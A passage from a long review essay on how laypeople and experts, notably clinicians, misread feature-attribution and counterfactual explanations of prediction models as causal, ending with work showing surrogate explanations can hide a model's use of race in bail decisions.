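One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a clinician who reads SHAP charts fluently may feel that they understand the model, and a normal shift never requires them to write out, step by step, how it produces a prediction. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in an authoritative source could make the illusion worse. All of this is extrapolation, because the original experiments were about household objects, not prediction models.

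### The form of a causal statement

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* argues that the format of feature-based explanations encourages people to read correlations as causes. A SHAP chart presents a few features as what produced the result, in the pattern "because X = x, therefore Y = y". For the tool that scores job-seekers, the sentence would be "because this person is over 55, the risk is high", and the reader can't tell from the wording whether "the risk" means the algorithm's score or the person's real chance of staying out of work. The chart is also short, since the counsellors saw only six of the 95 features the algorithm used. People's causal stories tend to contain only a few strong causes, so six features look much more like a story about a job-seeker than a summary of a formula with 95 inputs.

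Grammar alone can't explain why people hear causes. What they already believe ought to matter too. If a forecaster said "it will be fine tomorrow because the barometer is high", few listeners would conclude that barometers control the weather, because they already know something about barometers. An experiment with ordinary statistical charts has measured how much prior beliefs matter.

Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, first asked 92 online participants "How much will an increase in X cause an increase in Y?" for 56 pairs of concepts, without showing them any data. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of the 92 answered 1. For alcohol consumption and liver disorders, 85 answered 4 or 5. Another 229 people then answered the same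 questions next to a chart of made-up data, which showed anything from no association to a nearly perfect one. People gave higher ratings when the pair had already seemed likely to be causal, and when the chart showed a stronger association. Going from no association to the strongest one added about 1.3 points for pairs that had seemed unlikely to be causal, and about 1.0 for pairs that had seemed likely.

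Some increase is reasonable, because a real cause usually leaves an association in the data. But a chart of two variables cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence or a common cause, and ratings rose most where a causal link had seemed least plausible. The word "cause" in the question may have encouraged this. Individual ratings also varied widely, and prior belief, association and chart type together explained only 17% of the variation. If the pattern carries over to the sepsis chart, doctors would read a long bar for low blood pressure as causal both because they already connect blood pressure with serious illness and because the bar is long.

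The chart's use of bars may itself encourage people to read it causally. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Xiong and others in which people seemed to read causes into bar charts more than into scatterplots. Their own study can't confirm this because it paired each chart type with a different kind of data. A bar that compares two groups also differs from a bar in a SHAP chart, which shows one feature's share of a prediction.

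Some of the evidence on attribution charts comes from interviews. *EUCA* (2021), a user study of several explanation formats, reports that some participants "tended to assume feature attribution is causal". One of them, considering her health, said the chart showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". Remarks like hers show that the misreading happens, but testing whether the explanation caused it requires a comparison group that saw no explanation.

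### An experiment on salaries

Experiments with counterfactual explanations often test what people learn about the model. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, for example, participants saw an AI system's decisions about whether people were over a limit, judged how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted the system's decisions in new cases. Tešić and Hahn tested whether such explanations also change what people believe about the world. Their first experiment had 93 lay participants from an online panel, all native English speakers in the UK or Ireland.

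Everyone read that a friend called Tom was looking to increase his salary and had asked for advice. Tešić and Hahn divided the participants at random into three groups:

- The first group (30 people) read only that a range of factors are related to a higher salary.
- The second group (31 people) read that an AI system used these factors to predict salaries, and that it had predicted less than £30,000 a year for Tom.
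- The third group (32 people) read the same prediction, plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor. One of them stated that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

Tešić and Hahn made up nine factors. An advanced degree and the choice of public or private sector are plausible causes of a higher salary. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from it. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection with pay. The other two factors were hours of sleep and skiing several times a year.

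For each factor, participants answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The prediction question was whether they would expect employees with an advanced degree, for example, to have a higher salary as well. The action question was whether they would recommend that Tom start an advanced degree in the hope of increasing his salary. Where the time or expense might discourage a recommendation, participants were told to assume that Tom had the time and money. Both questions are necessary because a factor can predict salary without affecting it. Someone who rents a penthouse probably earns a lot, so that factor deserves a high prediction score, but renting one does not raise a person's salary.

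The results differed between the two questions. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Groups compared | Belief that the factors predict salary | Willingness to recommend acting on them |
|---|---|---|
| No AI / prediction only | Different (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Prediction only / prediction and explanation | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Higher with the explanation (p < 0.001) |
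| No AI / prediction and explanation | Different (p = 0.002) | Higher with the explanation (p < 0.001) |

The important result is in the middle row, where the explanations changed participants' advice but did not clearly raise their answers about prediction. The explanations seem to have changed what participants thought would happen if Tom acted, which is a belief about causes. If the explanations had only convinced people that office plants and high salaries go together, people might still have recommended a plant, but their answers about prediction should have gone up too. The first row also supports this interpretation, because hearing about the AI system changed beliefs about prediction without changing the advice. People were able to keep prediction and advice separate until they saw an explanation.

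The effect came from the seven less plausible factors, on which the groups' advice, taken together, clearly differed (p < 0.001). Their advice on the degree and the sector did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), probably because people recommended those steps anyway.

The effect was also small. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size (eta-squared) of 0.03, which means that a participant's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers. They describe the experiment as underpowered, or too small to detect such an effect reliably. This is a problem for the argument from the middle row, which shows "no clear difference" in belief about prediction, because an experiment with about 30 people in each group could have missed a modest difference.

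They therefore ran a second experiment with 271 people, half of whom also read a corrective note that weakened the effect. Among the rest, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend action, with no clear change in belief about prediction (p = 0.31). This time, recommendations also differed between people who saw only the prediction and people who heard nothing about an AI system (p = 0.02). So the prediction alone may also shift causal beliefs, but the explanation has a further effect.

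A recommendation is also indirect evidence of what someone believes. Buying an office plant is cheap and harmless, so a participant might suggest it without much faith that it would work. Tešić and Hahn tested only counterfactual explanations that named one factor at a time, in a field that everyone knows something about. They expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar fields, where people have fewer firm beliefs. It is unclear what this implies for a cardiologist, who knows the field very well but may never have thought about some of the model's features.

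### Leaky explanations

In the salary experiment, people drew a conclusion about the world from a statement about the model. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) show in *Explanation Navigator* that people also misread what an explanation implies about the model itself. They interviewed nine people who had all applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. The first stage of the interviews was about Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network.

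Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. The first was a SHAP chart. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to a better result. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed the same. After two minutes with each explanation, participants answered four questions using only what was in front of them, and said how they had reached their answers.

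No single explanation can answer all four questions. Each explanation has a scope, the set of questions it can answer correctly. The table shows how many of the nine participants drew a conclusion outside an explanation's scope.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | in scope | 7 | 9 |
| Did Alex's value of this feature help or hurt? | in scope | 4 | 6 |
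| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | in scope |
| What could Alex change to get a score of 50? | 3 | in scope | in scope |

The four people in the SHAP column thought a feature's score showed which way to change it. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them".

A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, so that a SHAP score is the feature's weight times Alex's value minus the average. Each missed payment takes 2 points off, and each year of credit history adds 2. If Alex has three more missed payments than average, the score for missed payments is −2 × 3 = −6. If Alex's credit history is three years shorter than average, the score for credit history is 2 × (−3) = −6. The two bars look identical, but Alex would need fewer missed payments and a longer history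 to raise the scores, so increasing both features would lower one of them.

The other columns contain similar leaps. Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual must be the most important ones, although a feature can matter a lot to a score without being part of the smallest change that would improve it. All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the ICE curves. But a steep curve shows only that the score would change a lot if the feature changed, and Alex's current value might still have contributed little to it.

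Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", by analogy with leaky abstractions in software. An abstraction lets programmers use a component without knowing how it works inside, and it leaks when they need the hidden details. An explanation also hides how it was produced. A reader can see which bar in the SHAP chart is longest without knowing that the scores are relative to an average, but they need to know this to work out what Alex should change. The chart doesn't show that anything is missing. Participants made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it, and they rarely concluded that the information wasn't there.

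The participants generally read the explanations correctly on the in-scope questions. They could therefore get full marks on a test of reading SHAP charts and still mistake correlations for causes.

Nine interviews can show how a misreading comes about but can't establish how common it is. The set-up may also have encouraged guessing, since people tend to assume that an interviewer's question has an answer. Xuan and colleagues tested possible remedies in the later stages of the interviews and in an online study with 316 people.

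### What studies of experts have measured

None of this work tested experts. No published study seems to have shown clinicians, lawyers or other professionals a post hoc explanation and then measured whether it changed their beliefs about what causes the outcome. Many studies have looked at clinicians and explanations, but they measured other things.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians looked at five synthetic patients whom a model had identified as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the clinicians saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a rule. They rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it, and whether they understood the explanation itself. They also ranked the five features they thought indicated high risk, and could revise the ranking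 after each explanation. Attribution charts had the most significant positive effects on every measure. But a feature can indicate risk as a cause or as a symptom, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them. Self-rated understanding also has a weakness, because Rozenblit and Keil found that people rate their understanding of something highly until they have to explain it.

Interviews provide more direct evidence. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 German cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to get worse. One cardiologist said that the counterfactuals show "which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk. Another said they would consider the SHAP chart when choosing doses and look into problems such as anaemia.

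Other clinicians saw the danger, including the internist, who pointed out that doctors cannot directly influence NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart that several clinicians regarded as the main factor. A cardiologist worried that the counterfactuals might prompt someone to give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step. It is hard to tell a misreading from good practice, because a doctor who checks for anaemia after seeing the chart may be relying on medical knowledge and using the chart only as a reminder. The interviewers had also asked whether the explanations gave any guidance on how to act.

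Clinicians seem to want guidance on what to do. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, cardiologists who saw the features behind a risk score for an irregular heartbeat readily accepted the prediction, and then asked, "Then what should I do?" A prediction model can't answer that question, but someone who needs an answer may be tempted to infer one from the feature shown as most important.

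The experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* measured a causal belief in physicians, though the AI system gave no explanations. The system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them. Whether a drug works is a causal question, so wrong output from an AI system can distort experts' causal judgements. It remains open whether a correct explanation of a prediction can do the same.

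The closest evidence outside medicine comes from the job-seeker tool. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* reports a field experiment in six job centres, three of which showed counsellors the SHAP features along with the algorithm's assessment. Counsellors gave a final assessment of each job-seeker's risk and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the seven features that best accounted for these assessments as the causes in the counsellors' minds. They then compared cases in which SHAP listed at least four of the seven with cases in which it listed none. The difference in confidence was 0.28 points larger in the centres that showed the explanations. When the comparison cases could include up to two of the seven, it was only 0.03 points larger.

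This fits the idea that counsellors took the chart as confirmation of their own causal beliefs, but nobody asked them what they thought causes unemployment. The seven features come from a statistical model of the counsellors' assessments. They made those assessments after seeing the algorithm's assessments, so some of the supposed beliefs may reflect the algorithm. A counsellor who considers a feature a useful warning sign but not a cause might also feel more confident on seeing it in the list.

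The evidence is clearer for medical researchers, because the mistake appears in their own papers. *Prediction or causality?* reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and found that 46 of them confused prediction with causation. In the prediction studies, the most common confusion was interpreting the predictors' effects as causal. That review covers research papers in general and includes little on post hoc explanations, but *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns that measures of variable importance are easily misinterpreted in the same way. Sarpong and Commey list misreadings of attribution scores from published applied papers. One is that a higher-scoring feature matters more "for the underlying phenomenon". Another is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, which is close to the mistake that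 four of the nine lay participants made about Alex.

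## Why does expert knowledge not protect against the misreading?

Medical knowledge should prevent some misreadings, such as concluding that a patient's ID number causes a disease because it appears at the top of an attribution chart. But a doctor can know what causes a disease without knowing what a model does with its inputs. If the chart shows a familiar cause, the doctor's training gives no reason to doubt the chart, and the match can look like proof that the model reasons as a doctor would. In the most direct experiment on this, doctors put more trust in models whose explanations matched their knowledge, even when a score next to the explanation indicated that it did not describe the model.

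### Butterflies and chest X-rays

Han and colleagues recruited 22 doctors from two Massachusetts hospitals and 22 computer science students. Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which image-classifying models to recommend. They first classified each image themselves. Then they saw an explanation of the model's prediction and chose one of five answers, which the researchers scored from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

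Each explanation consisted of a heatmap marking regions of the image and an "F-score" between 0 and 1 indicating how faithful the explanation was. Han and colleagues treat the explanation as a simple surrogate model and define the F-score as how often it gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model on altered copies of the image. Participants read instructions on how to interpret the score.

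Every task had four images, one for each combination of F-score (very high or very low, such as 0.95 or 0.05) and heatmap location (on the right or wrong part of the image). Participants read that each image involved a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate, so they had no reason to prefer one for its accuracy.

In the main task, participants had to tell lobar pneumonia, which shows up as a white patch in one lobe of the lung, from a pneumothorax, which shows up as a darker area. Doctors learn this in medical school and computer science students don't. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and the students may simply have been more comfortable with a numerical score. Han and colleagues therefore added two butterfly tasks, in which they could decide who had the knowledge:

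- **Male or female monarch.** The researchers taught the students that males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins, and taught the doctors nothing. If knowledge of the task is what matters, the students should now behave as the doctors do with X-rays.
- **Monarch or viceroy.** The researchers taught everyone that viceroys have a horizontal line on their hindwings. The two groups should now behave alike.

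The table shows how much each part of the explanation changed the average trust score.

| Group and task | Matching heatmap, when F-score is high | Matching heatmap, when F-score is low | High F-score, when heatmap matches | High F-score, when heatmap doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | +1.81 | +1.11 | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | +1.50 | +1.05 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
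| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80 |

In the viceroy task, where everyone was an expert, a matching heatmap raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points in both groups. The F-score changed trust by at most 0.3 points.

The pattern appeared in whichever group knew the subject. The students judged butterflies much as the doctors judged X-rays, so it does not come from medical training or from discomfort with numbers. The doctors could also use the F-score. When they judged butterflies, which they knew nothing about, and the heatmap was in the wrong place, they had no way of noticing the error, and a high score raised their trust by 0.80 points.

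The first column of numbers is easy to defend. When the F-score is high, the heatmap describes the model, so a heatmap on the wrong part of the chest is a good reason to reject the model. When the F-score is very low, the heatmap reveals almost nothing about the model, so it should not matter whether it covers the right anatomy. Yet between two equally accurate models with very low F-scores, the doctors rated the one with the anatomically correct heatmap 1.11 points higher, more than a quarter of the whole scale.

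Their comments fit the numbers. One doctor considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", and another called the heatmaps "more important than any F value stats". But a student relied on the F-score for the lungs "because I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

### How far to trust the result

The evidence is much stronger for experts than for laypeople. All eight tests of whether experts' trust followed the heatmap were significant. Only one of the four tests of whether laypeople's trust followed the F-score was significant, and it came from the doctors judging butterflies. The students' responses to the F-score in the X-ray task were small enough to be due to chance.

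The difference between doctors and students on X-rays is also less clear than the table suggests. When the heatmap matched but the F-score was low, doctors' trust was 0.91 points higher than students', but this difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The differences were significant only when the heatmap and the F-score were both good or both bad.

Han and colleagues misreport their significance threshold. They ran 36 tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36 to allow for that, which gives about 0.0014, but they report it as 0.0001. The results they mark as significant have p-values of up to 0.00077, which is consistent with a threshold of 0.0014. At 0.0001, three of the eight expert results would fail, including the doctors' +1.11, and so would the only significant lay result.

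The sample was already small, and the researchers kept only the experts who had classified all four images correctly. They describe keeping only the laypeople who got all four wrong. Someone guessing would get all four wrong one time in 16, so almost no laypeople should have remained, but the published statistics fit lay groups of about 20. The researchers probably filtered the laypeople differently than they describe.

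The biggest limitation is that the researchers drew the heatmaps in Adobe Illustrator for models that did not exist. They made each heatmap clearly right or clearly wrong, but real heatmaps are often neither. Each combination also appeared only once per task, so an unusual image could have shifted a result.

A doctor might also reasonably give little weight to an unfamiliar number. The F-score measures fidelity, and an explanation with high fidelity can still name the wrong features. Some doubt about a score of 0.95 would therefore be justified, but that is no reason to trust a heatmap that scores 0.05.

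### From a familiar cause to a trusted model

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) describes how dermatologists can come to trust a model when its explanation matches what they see. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma and the heatmap marks the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist looks there more closely, finds a feature that does suggest melanoma, and assumes that the model used it. But a heatmap shows only where the model found something useful, not what it found. The same region may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and image models are known to pick up on both.

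The same thing can happen with the sepsis chart, in four steps:

1. The doctor knows that sepsis lowers blood pressure, and knows why.
2. The chart names low blood pressure. The doctor recognises it and fills in the mechanism from memory, since the chart does not contain one.
3. The doctor credits the model with that mechanism and concludes that it gave a high score because the patient's circulation is failing.
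4. A model that follows the mechanism should work wherever the mechanism holds, so the doctor expects it to be right about the next patient too.

The first step is correct. The third can fail because the explanation is unfaithful, or because the model uses blood pressure for another reason. In past records, a low reading may often have led doctors to look for sepsis and record it. The model would then have learned when doctors suspect sepsis, which is less useful than learning when patients have it. The fourth step can fail even if the third is right, because a sound reason for one prediction is weak evidence that the model has sound reasons for the others. For the next patient, the model might rely on the code for the cancer ward.

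A doctor can understand sepsis correctly and still misjudge the model. Medical knowledge protects against false beliefs about what causes sepsis, but it also gives the doctor a medical explanation for why "lactate" appears on the chart, and that explanation makes the model look sound. A layperson reading the same chart has no such explanation to add.

Ease of reading may make this worse. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found that general users were more likely to read unstated information into explanations that were easy to understand. Clinicians may do the same with a chart in clinical vocabulary, because it is very easy for them to understand.

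### When a check against knowledge works

The doctors had good reason to compare the explanation with established medical knowledge. Hospitals ask experts to review models because experts can spot nonsense, and such comparisons have exposed real faults. Examples include the metal token in the X-rays and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, which stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge.

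How much such a check reveals depends on how often a bad model would pass it. Let a be the chance that a sound model's explanation matches what the expert expects, and b the chance that the explanation of a model relying on a shortcut does. If 80% of candidate models are sound, then after a match

P(sound | match) = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b)

For a mismatch, replace a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b. With invented values for a and b, the results are:

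| Situation | a | b | Chance the model is sound after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation, shortcut looks odd | 90% | 20% | 95% | 33% |
| Faithful explanation, shortcut looks medical | 90% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| Unfaithful explanation that looks sensible for any model | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The check works well in the first row. The metal token belongs there, because no radiologist would expect a model to find pneumonia in the corner of the image. An antibiotic order belongs in the second row. It sounds like a good reason to predict sepsis, so a match gives the expert almost no evidence that the model is sound. In the third row, the explanation looks the same whether or not the model is sound, so the expert learns nothing from it. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study were close to this situation when the F-score was very low.

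Even in the first row, the check is more useful for finding faults than for certifying models. A mismatch lowers the chance that the model is sound from 80% to 33%, while a match raises it only to 95%. Experts use the check well when they treat a mismatch as a warning and a match as weak evidence, but they first need some reason to think that the explanation is faithful.

The expert's knowledge also has to be reasonably complete. If a model has found a real pattern that nobody has described, its explanation will look wrong and the expert may reject a good model. Chanda and colleagues trained their system to look for criteria that dermatologists already use, and they acknowledge that it may therefore miss patterns that people do not observe.

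Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) want to make the check a formal requirement. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, they propose that developers repeat a SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 resampled versions of the data to see whether the ranking of features stays stable. They also say that a model should fail if its key explanations depend mainly on features without a plausible mechanism. But they state that SHAP explanations "should not be interpreted as evidence of causal effects". These positions are compatible as long as developers use the plausibility test only to reject models, not to approve them.

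The plausibility of a link is also weak evidence of its causal direction. The article's running example is a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive-care patients, and one of its top features is sepsis. Any doctor can think of a mechanism that connects the two. But *E. coli* infection is a common cause of sepsis, so for some patients the model may be using a consequence of the infection it is supposed to predict. The guidance recommends drawing a causal graph where possible, which would at least force developers to decide on the direction of cause and effect.

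### Weaker effects in more realistic settings

Chanda and colleagues also measured whether dermatologists trust a system more when its reasons resemble their own. The team trained its system on 3,611 skin images in which 14 dermatologists had marked criteria such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system looks for these criteria and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, so its written reasons do not come from a separate post hoc method.

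The study had 116 clinicians and three phases. In the first phase, the clinicians diagnosed images alone and marked the criteria they had used. In the second, they saw the system's diagnoses, and in the third, they saw its diagnoses with explanations. For each image, the researchers calculated the overlap between the clinician's criteria and the system's as twice the number of shared criteria divided by the total length of both lists. If the clinician lists two criteria and the system lists three, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4.

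When the clinician and the system agreed on the diagnosis, overlap and trust had a correlation of 0.087. This is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but tiny, because overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with trust scores from the second phase, when clinicians had seen no explanations, and found no clear correlation.

The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a single label, "melanoma simulator", explains the difference. It was the system's most common reason for diagnosing a mole, because one of the annotating dermatologists had used it for most moles, but many participants did not accept it as a reason.

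The effect is far smaller than the one in Han and colleagues' experiment, and the two studies measured different things. Han and colleagues compared obviously right heatmaps with obviously wrong ones. In the skin study, all the reasons came from a list of accepted criteria. Two clinicians' reasons for the same image had an average overlap of only 0.28, so a dermatologist could find reasons plausible even when they differed from their own. The study is therefore weak evidence of how dermatologists would react to a reason that contradicts what they know.

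Agreement on the diagnosis affected trust much more. Trust scores averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the system and 4.80 when they disagreed. Adding explanations raised trust by about 17.5% but did not clearly improve diagnostic accuracy.

Interviews with intensive-care staff also gave mixed results. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about an algorithm that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed the staff real alerts, each with the top three factors according to two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign.

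Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked trust to a match with their own thinking about the patient. A senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". These clinicians, who would use such a tool at work, openly described the habit that Han and colleagues measured.

But the clinicians also considered more than the explanations. Conflicts between the two methods worried them little as long as the alert was right. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and then examine the patient. Eleven said they came to trust the tool by using it repeatedly and seeing how patients fared. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and that experienced clinicians need them less once they know its record.

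This suggests that expert knowledge may do more harm when a committee approves a model than when a nurse uses it. A nurse can examine the patient and, over several months, learn how often the alerts are right. A committee approving a new model has no such experience, so a familiar-looking explanation could influence its decision more. The interviews can't settle this because every alert the clinicians saw was correct, so they don't show how a plausible explanation affects trust in a false alarm.

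### Data scientists make the mistake too

Data scientists also misread explanations of models, which suggests that doctors' mistakes don't come only from a lack of machine learning knowledge. In a 2020 study, researchers observed 11 data scientists using the SHAP software and a package for building readable models, and then surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

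Technical skill does not remove prior beliefs. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) points out that someone who has spent a long time building a model has expectations about it and will more readily accept an explanation that fits them, a tendency known as confirmation bias. According to the review, people also tend to take SHAP's charts at face value, and trust is especially high in widely used tools. A developer may therefore stop looking for faults once the chart shows the expected features.

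Data scientists have had years to get used to SHAP since the 2020 study, but the problem has persisted. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused such tools and trusted them too much. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still describe confusing attribution with causal effect as "a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains".

### Experts as authors

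Published papers show how experts interpret explanations when they have had plenty of time to think. The review mentioned earlier, which counted medical studies that confuse prediction with causation, did not focus on SHAP. The recent papers discussed here use attribution methods and can show how wording shifts from correlation to causation, but they are individual examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

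Changing "predicted risk" to "risk" is enough to cause the misreading. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) worked with healthcare practitioners to test explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Their example is a fictitious 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has trouble swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer at 31.9%.

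The instructions for participants correctly state that some features "increased the predicted risk", but in the paper's own description of the chart, the top five features "increased the risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer". The highest is difficulty swallowing, which is a symptom. If the woman's swallowing improved, the algorithm would give her a lower score, but any tumour would still be there. The chart shows heavy smoking, which does cause this cancer, in the same way.

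Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, go further by giving a mechanism. They used records of 829 patients from three Chinese hospitals to predict whether a bacterial liver abscess would return after treatment. After presenting the SHAP results, they write that diabetes and cancer "indirectly increase the recurrence risk by impairing the immune function". Later in the same discussion, they say that their results are statistical associations and that they have avoided over-interpreting them.

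The mechanism is medically reasonable because diabetes weakens the immune system, but the paper's data give it mixed support. In the training records, the abscess returned in 32% of patients with diabetes (73 of 227) and 14% of patients without it (40 of 279). In the third hospital, held out for validation, it returned in 19% of patients with diabetes (10 of 54) and 21% of those without (11 of 53). With only 21 recurrences there, the difference may be chance, or the patients may have differed in other ways. Either way, readers could not have seen the problem in the chart, and the immune mechanism makes it easy to overlook.

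The same paper shows how flexible medical knowledge can be. As the blood level of fibrinogen, a clotting protein, increased, its SHAP values first rose and then fell. The discussion suggests that this may reflect fibrinogen's two roles, in infection and in clotting, and labels this an inference that needs testing. An expert could probably have found a mechanism for a steady rise or a steady fall as well. If experts can find a mechanism for any curve, finding one is not evidence that the curve is right.

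A review by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis*, contains a similar contradiction. In the section on diagnosis, they write that models with SHAP analysis allow clinicians to "better understand the underlying biological mechanisms". In a later section, they warn that "equating feature importance with mechanistic relevance can be misleading", and recommend using such results only to choose candidates for further experiments. The later statement is correct, but a reader who stops at the section on diagnosis will see only the earlier one.

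Researchers can also avoid the causal misreading and still conclude that the model is fit. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predict whether a cycle of fertility treatment will lead to a live birth, using 7,773 cycles from one Chinese centre. In a section called "Interpretability versus causality", they explain that SHAP values "quantify statistical association within the model, not causal effects". Elsewhere, they note that the model relies mostly on established clinical factors, above all the woman's age and embryo quality, "supporting the biological plausibility of its predictions". Han and colleagues' doctors made the same inference when they counted a match with medical knowledge in the model's favour.

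In this case, the match comes partly from the label. "Embryo quality" is a five-level code that combines the quality of the embryos with the number the doctors transferred. Level 2 means two embryos, neither of high quality, and level 3 means a single high-quality embryo. The paper explains this in its methods section, but a clinician who sees only the chart will read "embryo quality" as a purely biological measure and find it reassuring.

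Fu and colleagues also have better evidence about whether the model is fit to use. They trained a version of it on cycles from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on cycles from 2023 and 2024. The AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.762 when they split the cycles at random. A clinic that used the model on later patients might see a similar drop in performance, and comparing the chart with a textbook could not have revealed it.

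## Can an explanation persuade experts to deploy a model they would reject if they saw inside it?

In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, law students who saw a summary of a bail model's rules were far more willing to deploy the model than those who saw the rules themselves. The summary was a surrogate that gave the same prediction as the bail model for about 98% of defendants. The bail model used race and gender, but the surrogate included neither.

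### A perfect imitation with the wrong feature

The chemotherapy rules in the cancer-ward example agreed with the model nearly every time but named the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can name the wrong feature even with perfect fidelity. Their example has two features, x1, which experts want the model to use, and x2, which they consider off limits. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and the outcome is 1 if x2 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

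- The model predicts 1 if x2 ≥ 0.
- The surrogate predicts 1 if x1 ≥ 0.

For a person with x1 = x2 = 0.7, the model and the surrogate both predict 1. For a person with x1 = x2 = −0.4, both predict 0. They agree on everyone in the data, so the surrogate's fidelity is 100%, yet it uses only the feature that the model ignores. Testing both on an invented person with x1 = 0.7 and x2 = −0.4 would expose the difference, because the model predicts 0 and the surrogate predicts 1. But fidelity is measured on people in the data, none of whom have such values.

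A surrogate can also make an acceptable model look as if it relies on a forbidden feature. If the model uses x1, a surrogate that uses x2 imitates it perfectly.

Real features are seldom exact copies of each other. A second theorem covers the more usual case, in which someone could largely reconstruct the forbidden features from the permitted ones. A zip code, for example, can reveal a lot about a person's race. The theorem puts a ceiling on how often a misleading surrogate disagrees with the model:

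disagreement ≤ A + 2B + C

A is how often the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the model. B is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that experts would accept. C is the extra disagreement from requiring the substitute's surrogate to look acceptable to experts. With invented values of 1%, 2% and 1%, the ceiling is 6%, so some misleading surrogate must have a fidelity of at least 94%.

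B depends on the model's predictions, so the surrogate doesn't have to recover anyone's race. Suppose race changes the prediction for two defendants in every 100. A surrogate that ignores race can then reach 98% fidelity even if no other feature reveals race. An auditor looking for discrimination would most want to know about the two defendants it gets wrong.

### The bail experiment

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge should release only people who are unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records have 37 features and label defendants "risky" if they fled or committed a new crime after release.

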